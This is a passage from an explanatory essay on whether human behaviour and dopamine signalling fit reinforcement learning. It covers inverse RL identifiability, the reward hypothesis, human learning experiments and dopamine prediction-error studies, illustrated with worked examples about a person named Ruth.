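Here Q(a) is the value of action a, and λ (lambda) sets how random the choices are. If Ruth eats cake nine nights in ten, the ratio of the two probabilities is 9, so cake must be worth λ × ln 9, or about 2.2λ, more to her than no cake. We can therefore use how often she skips cake to infer how strongly she prefers it. But the formula assumes that whatever she does more often is better for her by her own standards, and that her mistakes are random. If she eats cake nine nights in ten because she gives in to temptation, we would still infer a strong preference for cake.

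Economists use the same formula for a different reason. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume a person always takes the best action, but that the observer can't see everything that affects which action is best. On this view, Ruth may skip the cake whenever she has had a large lunch, and her choices look random to us only because we don't know what she ate. The probabilities are the same on both views, so we can't tell from them whether she makes mistakes.

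Even if the formula is right, Ruth's choices in a single environment do not determine her reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show this by counting in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With three states and two actions in each, there are six rewards to find. Ruth's policy supplies only three independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves three numbers free, one for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that we can give the states any values and still find a reward that fits her policy.

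Ruth's choices do not separate immediate rewards from later ones. When she walks to the corner near her café, she may like the corner, or she may only want the coffee. If the café closes and she still walks to the corner, she probably likes the corner. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the reward, again up to an added constant. Two different discount rates can also be enough. The observer must know the discount rates and how random the choices are, and the reward must stay the same throughout.

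Their theorem treats the reward as a function of the state and the action. If the reward may also depend on where the action leads, changing the environment is no longer enough to identify it. Suppose Ruth receives an extra 0.9 whenever she arrives at the corner and loses 1 when she walks away on the next step. With γ = 0.9, the later loss is worth 0.9 when she arrives, so the two cancel and she behaves as if neither existed. Closing or moving the café would not reveal them, but changing her discount rate would, because they would no longer cancel. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a state-dependent term of this kind.

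Other researchers model the mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman that estimates someone's preferences and biases together, including a tendency to give too much weight to whatever is close in time. Suppose Ruth divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Eating cake gives her 5 units of pleasure, but the next day she feels unwell, which gives her 8 units of discomfort. On the day she can eat the cake, the pleasure counts for 5 and the discomfort for only 8/2 = 4, so she eats it. Five days earlier, the pleasure counts for 5/6, or about 0.83, and the discomfort for 8/7, or about 1.14, so she would rather not eat it.

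If Ruth discounted at a constant rate, she would have the same preference on Sunday and Friday. A model that gives extra weight to the present can explain why she might leave cake off her shopping list on Sunday and then buy a slice on Friday evening, and it supports her claim that she wants to be healthy. But a perfect maximiser who enjoys cake more on Friday evenings would do the same. We can call Friday's purchase a mistake only if we have already decided that giving extra weight to the present is a mistake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work of this sort also assumes that the person's policy does not change over time. If Ruth is only gradually discovering what cake does to her, her early choices are a poor guide to what she wants.

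The remaining option is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want to win the money and have concluded from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he holds the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here, yet they lead to the same action. If we could see Alice's decision procedure, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided we knew which parts represented each. The as-if reading cannot provide this evidence, because it is evidence about mechanism.

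### Must a person's goals fit one number?

So far we have assumed that Ruth has a reward to find, as she must if the reward hypothesis is right and every goal comes down to maximising one expected total. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history comes about. They then prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if these preferences meet five conditions:

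| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. |
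| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. |

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that we can give every history a number for how good it is. We could then define the reward at each step as the amount by which that number rises. But such a reward might depend on everything Ruth has ever done. The fifth condition ensures that there is a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. If u is the worth of a history, t a step and h the history that follows it, then

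u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual discounted total, except that the discount may differ from step to step.

Some simple goals do not fit. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of moving around a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also describe a task with two states and two actions in which the agent must take a different action in each state. Suppose Ruth has one drink in the morning and one in the afternoon, and wants one to be tea and the other coffee, in either order. If the state is only the time of day, no Markov reward can make both of her good plans better than both of the bad ones:

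| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Good plan | tea | coffee |
| Good plan | coffee | tea |
| Bad plan | tea | tea |
| Bad plan | coffee | coffee |

The two good plans together contain a morning tea, a morning coffee, an afternoon tea and an afternoon coffee, and so do the two bad plans. Both pairs therefore earn the same total reward, which would be impossible if each good plan earned more than each bad one.

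Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth condition, under which putting a step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. Ruth's preferences break this condition, because she prefers coffee to tea in the afternoon if she had tea that morning, and tea to coffee if she had coffee. A reward can still fit her preferences if the state includes the morning's drink and she is rewarded in the afternoon for choosing the other one. The counterexample is therefore less damaging to the reward hypothesis than it first appears, but it does mean we can't settle on a person's states first and then expect to find a reward that fits them. Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small random environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, no Markov reward could express some of the tasks.

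Goals with limits cause a different problem, because they can violate independence. Suppose Ruth wants as much cake as possible, as long as she expects to average no more than one slice a night. She prefers one slice to two, because two would break her rule. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets any cake. Her rule allows a half chance of two slices, which averages one, so she prefers that to a half chance of one slice. Mixing both options with the same chance of no cake has reversed her preference, which independence forbids. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward numbers can always pick out a set of acceptable policies, even where one number can't. However, an agent with several rewards is no longer maximising a single total.

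People's choices sometimes violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of problems that show this. In the first, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. The two problems differ only in an 89 per cent chance that both options share, which pays £1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part should not affect which option a person prefers.

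People also violate the fifth condition when they change their minds as a reward gets closer, as Ruth does about cake. Her preference between "cake" and "no cake" reverses when the same five uneventful days come before each.

The evidence on the other three conditions is less clear. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people's choices between gambles formed cycles, which violates transitivity, but psychologists have since disputed how common this is. Continuity would fail for someone who would not accept even the smallest risk to a child's life for a cup of coffee, but people who say this about themselves still drive their children to cafés, which carries such a risk. Completeness fails if some goods cannot be compared, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to deny that such goods exist. But someone who can't decide between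 two careers may have no preference, or may have one without yet knowing it.

Bowling and colleagues reply that human irrationality is no objection to their account, because having a goal is different from pursuing it well. Someone who makes Allais's choices may have a consistent goal but be bad at judging gambles. This reply protects the reward hypothesis but makes it very hard to test on people, since we would have to know which of their choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Tversky asked people what the rational choice was in Allais's problem. People disagreed, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer.

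## Do people in learning experiments behave as reinforcement learning models predict?

We can't tell from watching Ruth what reward she is after, but a psychologist can avoid much of this problem by choosing the reward. In a typical experiment, people press keys to earn points or the word "correct", and most of them try to do well, so the psychologist can study how they learn. If the mechanism reading is right and people use prediction errors to correct stored values, their choices, including their mistakes, should reflect this.

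Reinforcement learning models have never fit human behaviour perfectly. *Reinforcement learning and human behavior* (Shteingart and Loewenstein, 2014) reviewed several findings that are hard to explain with these models. For example, people often switch to another option after a surprisingly good payoff, when the delta rule would make them more likely to stay. In one gambling task with four options, "repeat after a win, switch after a loss" described half of the participants better than reinforcement learning models did. A more elaborate model might explain these findings, but more recent work casts doubt on the delta rule itself.

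### Mistakes that people repeat

Collins's seven datasets cover 594 people, including children as young as eight and people with schizophrenia. Participants see pictures of things such as a cat, a cow and an elephant, one at a time, and have to find out which of three keys goes with each. After every press, the screen shows whether the key was correct. Each block of the task has two to six pictures, and each picture usually comes up 10 to 15 times.

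The delta rule keeps a separate value for each pairing of key and picture, so it should learn about the cat equally fast however many other animals there are. But people are close to perfect with only a few pictures and improve gradually with six. Psychologists attribute this to working memory, the limited, short-lived store that lets someone hold a phone number in mind while dialling it. Earlier models, including Collins's own, used working memory to explain the fast learning and the delta rule to explain the gradual learning.

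Collins tested this combination by looking at mistakes. Suppose the middle key is correct for the cat, and someone has pressed the left-hand key three times and the right-hand key once. Under the delta rule, every mistake produces a negative prediction error and lowers the value of the key pressed. The left-hand key should therefore have the lower value of the two, and the next mistake should more often be the right-hand key. For every wrong press, Collins counted how often the person had already made that mistake with that picture, and how often they had made the other mistake.

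When people had few pictures to learn, they tended to make whichever mistake they had made less often, as the delta rule predicts. The tendency weakened as the number of pictures grew, and with six pictures it disappeared in four of the five datasets that tested that many. In two datasets it reversed late in learning, so that people with many pictures to learn favoured the mistake they had made more often. Carelessness can't explain this, because people pressing at random often enough to hide the tendency would have done much worse at the task than they did.

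Models that combine working memory with the delta rule predict that people will still clearly avoid their old mistakes with six pictures. Making the delta rule ignore mistakes altogether doesn't solve the problem, because working memory still steers people away from some of them. To cancel this out, the slow process has to push people back towards their mistakes. The slow process in the best-fitting model does so by the rule

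H becomes H + α(1 − H)

where H is the strength of the link between a picture and a key. This is the delta rule with 1 in place of the reward, so pressing a key strengthens the link even if the key was wrong. If all three keys start at 1/3 and α = 0.5, pressing the same wrong key twice has opposite effects under the two rules:

| | Value under the delta rule | Strength of the habit |
|---|---|---|
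| Before any press | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one mistake | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| After two mistakes | 0.08 | 0.83 |

In the best-fitting model, a mistake can strengthen the link less than a correct press does, but cannot weaken it. A model combining working memory with this process fit better than one combining working memory with the delta rule in all seven datasets, six with truthful feedback and one in which 34 people sometimes received misleading feedback.

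Collins calls the slow process habit-like, but she did not test whether people would keep pressing a key after the reward lost its value, as Adams and Dickinson did with rats. Researchers dispute the use of that test in people. One well-known experiment seemed to show that long practice turns people's choices into habits, but several attempts to replicate it failed. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues that the apparent habits came from flaws in how the experiment devalued the reward.

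### How memory and habit learn together

A person shown six pictures would learn little using only one of these processes, because working memory soon fades and habit only repeats what the person has already done. The example of Ruth's coffee shows how much better a person can do with both.

Suppose one café serves a good cup eight days in ten and another does so two days in ten. Ruth remembers only the last cup she had at each. She goes to the café where that cup was better, and picks at random if neither was. In the long run, this takes her to the better café on 80 per cent of days, so over 50 days she would make about 40 visits there and 10 to the other. If each visit strengthens a habit by the rule above, starting from 0 with α = 0.1, the two habits reach strengths of about 0.99 and 0.65. Her habits now favour the better café, although the quality of the coffee never affected them directly.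 On a morning when she is too distracted to remember the last cups, her habits will tend to take her to the better café.

In Collins's simulations, the habit process chose at chance on its own, but giving a simple memory half the control over choices was enough for the habit process to favour the better option. These simulations lasted only 20 or 50 choices, and the habit rule doesn't include forgetting. Over hundreds of visits, both of Ruth's habits would approach a strength of 1 and the preference would fade, so the model would need another mechanism to maintain it.

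If Ruth works like this, nothing in her stores an expected reward and gradually corrects it, so she is not a reinforcement learner if being one requires that mechanism. But she does use past rewards to choose in ways that bring her more reward, and she would adjust if the cafés changed places. So it seems fair to call the whole person a reinforcement learner in a broad sense, even if neither process is one on its own. Someone who calls her that will be right that she improves, but could still be wrong about which mistakes she will repeat.

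The answer also depends on where we draw the line between memory and reinforcement learning. Collins's formula for working memory is a version of the delta rule. After a correct answer its step size is 1, so the stored number becomes the latest reward and then fades. Collins doesn't count this as reinforcement learning in the usual sense because it forgets quickly and has a small capacity. With a looser definition, we could say that she has found a reinforcement learning process that learns and forgets unusually quickly, alongside a habit.

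### The memory missing from the classic models

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein and colleagues used neural networks to search for a rival rule rather than starting with one. Their 862 participants made 617,871 choices in total, in blocks of 150. Each choice was among four options worth between 1 and 100 points, and these values drifted over the block. The points did not affect anyone's pay, but people still did much better than chance.

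The researchers first built the best classic model they could. It used the delta rule, gradual forgetting and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. They then kept its structure but put neural networks in place of its formulas, so that an option's new value could be any function of its old value and the latest reward. After that, they let the networks use more information. They also trained a recurrent network, a general-purpose neural network that carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. All the models learned from one group of people and had to predict the choices of another:

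| Model | What it can use to update an option's value | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | nothing | 25% |
| Best classic model | old value and latest reward, in a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| Free-form rule | old value and latest reward, in any formula | 60.8% |
| Free-form rule with context | latest reward and the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Free-form rule with memory | latest reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
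| Recurrent network | no fixed update; can draw on all past choices and rewards | 68.3% |

The free-form rule could have taken almost any shape, but it ended up close to the delta rule and predicted no better. The delta rule therefore seems to be a good way of combining an old value with a new reward. It falls short because people's choices depend on more than those two numbers.

The model that closed the gap has separate memories for rewards and actions. The reward memory does not record which option a reward came from. Parts of it track the last few rewards, while others track the whole block. This memory mainly changes how sensitive the person is to reward. When sensitivity is high, a difference of a few points strongly affects whether the person chooses the same option again.

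This model converts a reward of 70 points directly into a new value, which is higher or lower depending on how the block has gone so far. It doesn't compare the reward with what the person expected from that option, so there is no reward prediction error for it. The model still updates gradually, because its reward memory shifts a little after each reward. This memory tracks how rewarding the task has been, whereas the classic model gradually updates its estimate of what each option is worth.

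The classic models fail to capture how people respond to rising and falling rewards. Suppose two people have each chosen the same option twice in a row. One won 40 points and then 60, and the other won 80 and then 60. If both started with a value of 50 and α = 0.5, the delta rule would give the first person a value of 52.5 and the second 62.5, so the second should be more likely to choose it again. Eckstein and colleagues found instead that people were more likely to repeat a choice after its reward had risen, as if they expected the rise to continue. The models with context or memory reproduced this preference. People also tended to press one key many times and then try all four in turn, and the model with memory came closest to matching these sequences.

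Because Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everyone, some of its success might come from differences between people. A network with a memory could infer from someone's early choices what sort of player they are. This would improve its predictions, but the improvement wouldn't be evidence about how people learn. The researchers ran checks which suggest that this doesn't explain their main results, but they accept that it may have contributed.

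### Models discovered by AI

Neural networks predict people's choices well, but it is hard to see how they do it. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used a language model to search for readable formulas instead. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, extended this approach with a system that writes short computer programs to predict a person's next choice, repeatedly edits the most successful ones, and then simplifies them. The human data came from Eckstein's 862 participants, so this is a new analysis, not an independent replication. The best programs beat a standard handcrafted model by 5.8 percentage points and came within a point of a recurrent network.

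The programs need only a simple rule to update the value of the option a person has just chosen, which is to replace it entirely with the latest reward. They at first seemed to use prediction errors for this, but the researchers found that the simpler rule was enough when they tested the effect of removing each part. The values of the other three options drift towards the recent average reward.

This implies, oddly, that a high reward from several choices ago should make someone more likely to switch, because it raised the values of the other options, while newer rewards have erased its effect on the value of the chosen one. Under the delta rule, it should make them more likely to stay. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found that a high latest reward made people more likely to stay, while high rewards from two to ten choices back made them more likely to switch. This pattern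 also fits the preference for rising rewards.

The programs agree less well with Collins's account of habit. In two of them, the tendency to repeat a choice could drop to zero after a single different choice. The data gave this some support. After one departure, people were more likely to return to an option if they had chosen it five times in a row than if they had chosen it twice, but beyond about five the chance of returning fell. If habit grew with every repetition, that chance should have kept rising. The tasks are different, so each account could be right about its own task, but we can't assume that one habit process explains both.

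The same method produced different programs for other species. For fruit flies choosing between two odours, the programs kept a prediction-error rule with a variable step size. Because the method can produce such rules where they help, it is more significant that the human programs did not need one for the chosen option. Kasenberg and colleagues still regard the programs as hypotheses to test, since a program can predict behaviour without working as the brain does.

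Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, used different data, including 548 people in a task that involves planning two steps ahead and 386 people in one where the best of three options changed every 15 trials. Their AI-written models also fit better on average than standard reinforcement learning models. This does not necessarily count against prediction errors, because a model can fit better by keeping the delta rule and adding something to it.

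A stricter test would check a discovered theory's new predictions on new people. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) did this successfully in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, but their participants chose between options using expert ratings rather than learning from reward.

### Learning about things that do not matter

*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that people learn automatically from reward. In the first experiment, 504 people chose between two coloured options, drawn each time from a set of four. A choice produced either a gold coin, which counted towards a cash bonus, or a worthless black one. Each colour had its own slowly changing chance of producing gold. The computer randomly decided which option appeared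 on each side, so the side had nothing to do with the reward. The researchers told participants this and let them start only after they had answered every question about the rules correctly.

The crucial trials are those in which both colours differ from the two on the previous trial. The last coin then gives no information about either option, so it should not affect whether someone chooses left or right. But people chose the same side again 47 or 48 per cent of the time after a gold coin, and only 43 or 44 per cent after a black one. The effect remained even when the random positions were explained with a story about leaves blowing in the wind.

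The bias was small, but people who gave more weight to the side chose the better colour less often and earned less. In a second experiment, 158 people did the task on three consecutive days, and the bias was at least as strong on the third day as on the first. When Ben-Artzi and colleagues made position matter and colour irrelevant, people learned about colour in the same way. People with a lower working memory capacity showed more of this irrelevant learning, which suggests that working memory helps to limit it.

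A habit that ignores outcomes can't explain these results, because people's choice of side depended on whether they had just won. Deliberate use of memory is a poor explanation too, because they knew that the side was irrelevant. The influence of a reward was weaker two trials later and weaker still after three, as we would expect if people were gradually updating a value for each side. But an involuntary memory of the last few outcomes might produce a similar pattern, and Ben-Artzi and colleagues mainly compared a model that learns about sides with one that does not. Their results are strong evidence that rewards influence people automatically, but weaker evidence that this influence follows the delta rule.

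### Rewards that depend on a goal

In all these experiments, the reward is a coin, a number of points or the word "correct". Outside the laboratory, the same event can be a reward one day and not the next. Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, studied this with abstract images. Before each trial, participants saw two images, one labelled the goal and the other the non-goal. They then saw one of six pictures and pressed one of three keys. The correct key produced the goal image. The images were worth nothing in themselves, but participants still learned from them which key went with each picture.

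People learned less well from goal images than from points, even when the goal stayed the same throughout a block. Performance fell further as the number of pairs of goal and non-goal images in a block rose from one to four, although only one pair mattered on any trial. People did not become noticeably worse at recognising the goal image when it appeared. They seem to have had difficulty because turning images into rewards uses some of the working memory they need to learn which keys to press.

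A second experiment kept the number of images constant but varied how easily people could sum them up. In some blocks, a single feature was enough; for example, every goal might be purple. In others, people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They learned the keys better when one feature was enough. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people replace a list of goals with a simple rule, which they can eventually store in long-term memory and apply automatically.

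If this is right, the r in the delta rule does not always come directly from the environment. People may have to work it out from what they see and what they are trying to do, and they can learn badly because this step is hard. We can't tell from these experiments what happens to r afterwards. Molinaro and Collins include a reinforcement learning process in their model but leave open how the brain implements it. Every block in these two experiments also had six pictures, and Collins found that at that number people in most of her datasets had stopped avoiding their old mistakes.

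### What the experiments rule out

In simple tasks with immediate feedback, people do not seem to choose mainly by keeping one expected reward for each option and adjusting it a little after each outcome. The free-form model in Eckstein and colleagues' study is the most general evidence for this, because it covers every formula that uses only an option's old value and its latest reward. But people clearly do learn from reward, since they beat chance in nearly every block of that experiment and were more likely to choose left again after finding a gold coin there.

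A defender of the classic models could say that people do update values this way, but for states the experimenter has not considered. Shteingart and Loewenstein point out that a task with one state and two actions may look different to the person doing it. She may think that her last choice affects what happens next, or that she is playing against an opponent who is trying to predict her. The delta rule would then make different predictions. This is a reasonable reply to the failure of any one model, but nobody can test it until the defender specifies the states.

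Most of these tasks also leave out delayed reward. In Collins's and Eckstein's experiments, a choice doesn't affect which options come next, so they can't test the γV(next) part of the learning rule, by which the corner near Ruth's café would gain value because it leads to coffee.

They also do not show that gradual value learning is absent. A model that combined working memory, habit and the delta rule could also reproduce the pattern of mistakes in Collins's data, although it fit less well than a model with only working memory and habit. Collins also cites experiments that tested people without feedback some time after learning, when working memory could no longer help them. In these tests, people's choices depended on what they had learned gradually, in line with standard reinforcement learning accounts.

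## Does the brain compute what reinforcement learning requires?

A learning process in Ruth's brain may have little effect on the choices she makes in an hour of pressing keys. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether the mechanism reading is true, so neuroscientists have looked for prediction errors in the brain itself. They have mostly studied midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Many of these neurons send fibres to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain involved in learning and in choosing actions.

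### A light and a drop of juice

The error they have looked for is the temporal-difference error, usually written δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. This is the same error that gave value to the corner near Ruth's café.

Suppose a thirsty monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1, with γ = 0.9. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so we can treat the value of waiting for it as 0. The state after the juice also has a value of 0, because no more juice follows. The value of the light starts at 0 and rises to 1 as the monkey learns.

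| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on to get juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped well below its normal rate when the juice would have come. The light had come on more than a second earlier, and nothing happened at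 that moment to cause the dip, so it must reflect an expectation of juice at a particular time. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons showed each of these responses.

According to the dopamine reward prediction error hypothesis, dopamine neurons broadcast temporal-difference errors to other parts of the brain, which use them to correct predictions and learn which actions to take. The neurons would have to receive information about the reward, whatever its source, and about changes in the prediction, combine the two, and send the result to the places where the brain makes its predictions. Schultz and colleagues also had to assume that the brain keeps track of the time since the light came on. Their model gives each moment after the light its own adjustable weight, but they admitted that neuroscientists knew virtually nothing about how a brain might do this.

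Recordings can't show that the bursts cause learning, but experimenters have tested this using an effect called blocking. An animal that already expects a reward after one cue learns almost nothing about a second cue presented with it. If the first cue has a value of 1 and the reward is worth 1, the error is 0, so the animal has nothing to correct. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used light to make rats' dopamine neurons fire at the moment of the reward, and the rats then did learn about the second cue. Other experimenters have found that briefly silencing these neurons has the effect of a negative error. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes a similar result in monkeys. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer a picture followed by juice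 and dopamine stimulation to one followed by juice alone.

Dopamine bursts can therefore drive learning, but the animals may not be learning values. In three experiments with rats, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* found that artificial bursts helped the rats learn which event followed which cue, but did not give value to the cues that came before the bursts. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine while rats learned about cues that had nothing to do with reward. In that case r and both values are 0, so δ should be 0 too, but dopamine release still varied with how wrong the rats' predictions about the cues were. This fits better with an animal that is learning a model of its surroundings than with one that only stores values.

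### A signal for repeating actions

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found that some dopamine in mice seems to teach them to repeat an action regardless of its result. The mice heard a burst of overlapping tones and had to go to one side if most were low and the other if most were high. In the ventral striatum, at the front of the brain, dopamine rose with rewards and dipped when a reward failed to come. In the tail of the striatum, further back, dopamine rose when the mice turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it did not change significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than usual.

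An action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes, counted as 1, and how strongly its past behaviour in that situation predicted the action. If a mouse's past behaviour predicts a left turn after high tones with a strength of 0.5, turning left produces an error of 0.5. Once the strength reaches 0.9, the same turn produces an error of 0.1. The term 1 − H in Collins's habit rule has the same form.

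Dopamine in the tail of the striatum changed as this account predicts. It fell as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in the speed and angle of the turns. It was lower when a mouse had made the same response to the same sound the time before, and it rose again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. In the ventral striatum, dopamine changed in the opposite direction in all three cases, except that it dipped early in learning, as it should if dopamine there reflects expected reward.

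When the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail as the mice made a choice, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice over the session. Triggering it when the mice learned the outcome had no such effect, and the mice did not seek out places where they had received the stimulation. The signal therefore seems to strengthen the link between a sound and an action without being rewarding.

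In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, an agent that learned only from action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it started by choosing at random and then kept repeating those choices. An agent that learned only from reward did master it, and one with both processes learned faster. Similarly, mice with damage to the tail of the striatum learned more slowly than healthy mice and never became as accurate. Temporarily switching off neurons there had little effect early in training, but the effect grew steadily once mice chose correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time. It seems that mice first find the right response by learning from reward, and that repetition then makes it stable.

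However, dopamine in the same region also responds to threats, such as a loud noise or a puff of air, and other laboratories have proposed that it signals errors in predicting danger. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw threat responses in their mice and suggest that different groups of neurons may be responsible.

### Fewer rewards, the same learning

The action prediction error adds a second kind of learning but leaves the first in place. A result from 2026 is more awkward for the standard theory, because it concerns the dopamine that seemed to fit best. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect a drop of sugar water just over a second after a short tone. They varied the gap between one reward and the next tone, and counted how many pairings of tone and sugar water it took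 before the mice began to lick in anticipation. The last column below multiplies the gap by the number of pairings, ignoring the short time each pairing takes:

| Gap | Pairings needed | Gap × pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When pairings of a tone with sugar water were up to ten minutes apart, mice learned after about the same total time, however many pairings they had in that time. Mice with one-minute gaps had ten pairings for every one that mice with ten-minute gaps had, but seem to have learned nothing extra from the other nine. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 pairings with one-minute gaps and 3.6 with ten-minute gaps. Mice that received shocks instead of sugar water also learned in a third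 as many pairings when the shocks were three times as far apart. The rule failed at gaps of an hour, where it predicted learning after 1.3 pairings.

An ordinary temporal-difference learner updates its estimate after every pairing, so it should learn more from more pairings. With a step size of 0.05, one pairing raises the value of the tone from 0 to 0.05, while ten raise it to about 0.40. Longer gaps can help such a learner a little, because the waiting time between rewards loses value, which makes the tone stand out more. But in Burke and colleagues' simulations, this effect was far too small to reproduce the results.

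They also ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice with one-minute gaps still learned slowly when they had only six pairings a day, so the number of rewards per day was not responsible. Leaving these mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their last reward made no significant difference. Playing a different, unrewarded tone every minute during the ten-minute gaps did not slow learning.

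In another group, tones came a minute apart but sugar water followed only half of them. The mice that learned needed only 45 rewards, about half as many as mice that got sugar water after every tone, even though each unrewarded tone should produce a negative prediction error and slow learning. The rewards were about two minutes apart, so the gap between rewards seems to matter more than the gap between tones. Two of the ten mice never learned to lick, although their dopamine neurons came to respond to the tone.

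This group also provided a test of the dips. Once the tone has a value of 0.5, δ should be 0.45 when the tone sounds and −0.5 when the sugar water does not arrive, so the burst and the dip should develop together. In the mice, the burst appeared after about 25 unrewarded tones and the dip only after about 107. This is the reverse of the order in Schultz and colleagues' original simulation, where the model learned the timing of the reward well before its response moved to the earliest cue.

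### Learning backwards from the reward

Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which animals learn retrospectively. When a reward arrives, the animal updates its estimate of how often the cue comes before the reward. It then works out how often the reward follows the cue by Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose Ruth's café puts a blackboard outside on 50 mornings out of 100. It gives away biscuits on five of those 50 mornings and never without the blackboard, so P(cue | reward) is 1. The ratio of biscuit mornings to blackboard mornings is 5/50, so the chance of a biscuit when the blackboard is out is 1 × 5/50, or 10 per cent.

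The result about gaps follows from how the model updates the two parts of this formula. It adjusts the ratio P(reward)/P(cue) continuously, but can adjust P(cue | reward) only when a reward comes. Both parts have to describe the same stretch of the past for the calculation to make sense, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each one must change P(cue | reward) ten times as much. In this model, dopamine controls when and how much the animal learns about the causes of an event, and does not measure an error in predicted value.

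A temporal-difference model can also use a step size that grows with the time between rewards. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, this version scored 353, close to the retrospective model's 347 and better than the ordinary version's 446. However, it still needed more total time when rewards were further apart. Burke and colleagues object that the modification is ad hoc, since a learner that updates at every moment has no obvious reason to scale its steps by the time between rewards.

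The retrospective model also predicts that only rewards that come without the cue will erase the memory of it. If the sugar water stops, mice stop licking because P(reward) falls, but P(cue | reward) stays the same because no reward arrives to change it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training mice on two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar water half the time. Some mice then heard only A, without reward, until they stopped licking. When the rewards returned, these mice started licking to A again within a few trials. Other mice kept getting sugar water after B while A went unrewarded. They relearned A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40 per cent never relearned it. Suppressing dopamine during the rewards after B protected the memory of A.

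Defenders of prediction errors can explain some of this by supposing that the mice treat the unrewarded period as a new situation and keep their old values for the old one. To test this, another group of mice had five days of A without reward, then separate days of B with reward. If the mice had already stored A's old value, the later rewards should not have affected it. But these mice were also slow to relearn A.

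### The case for keeping prediction errors

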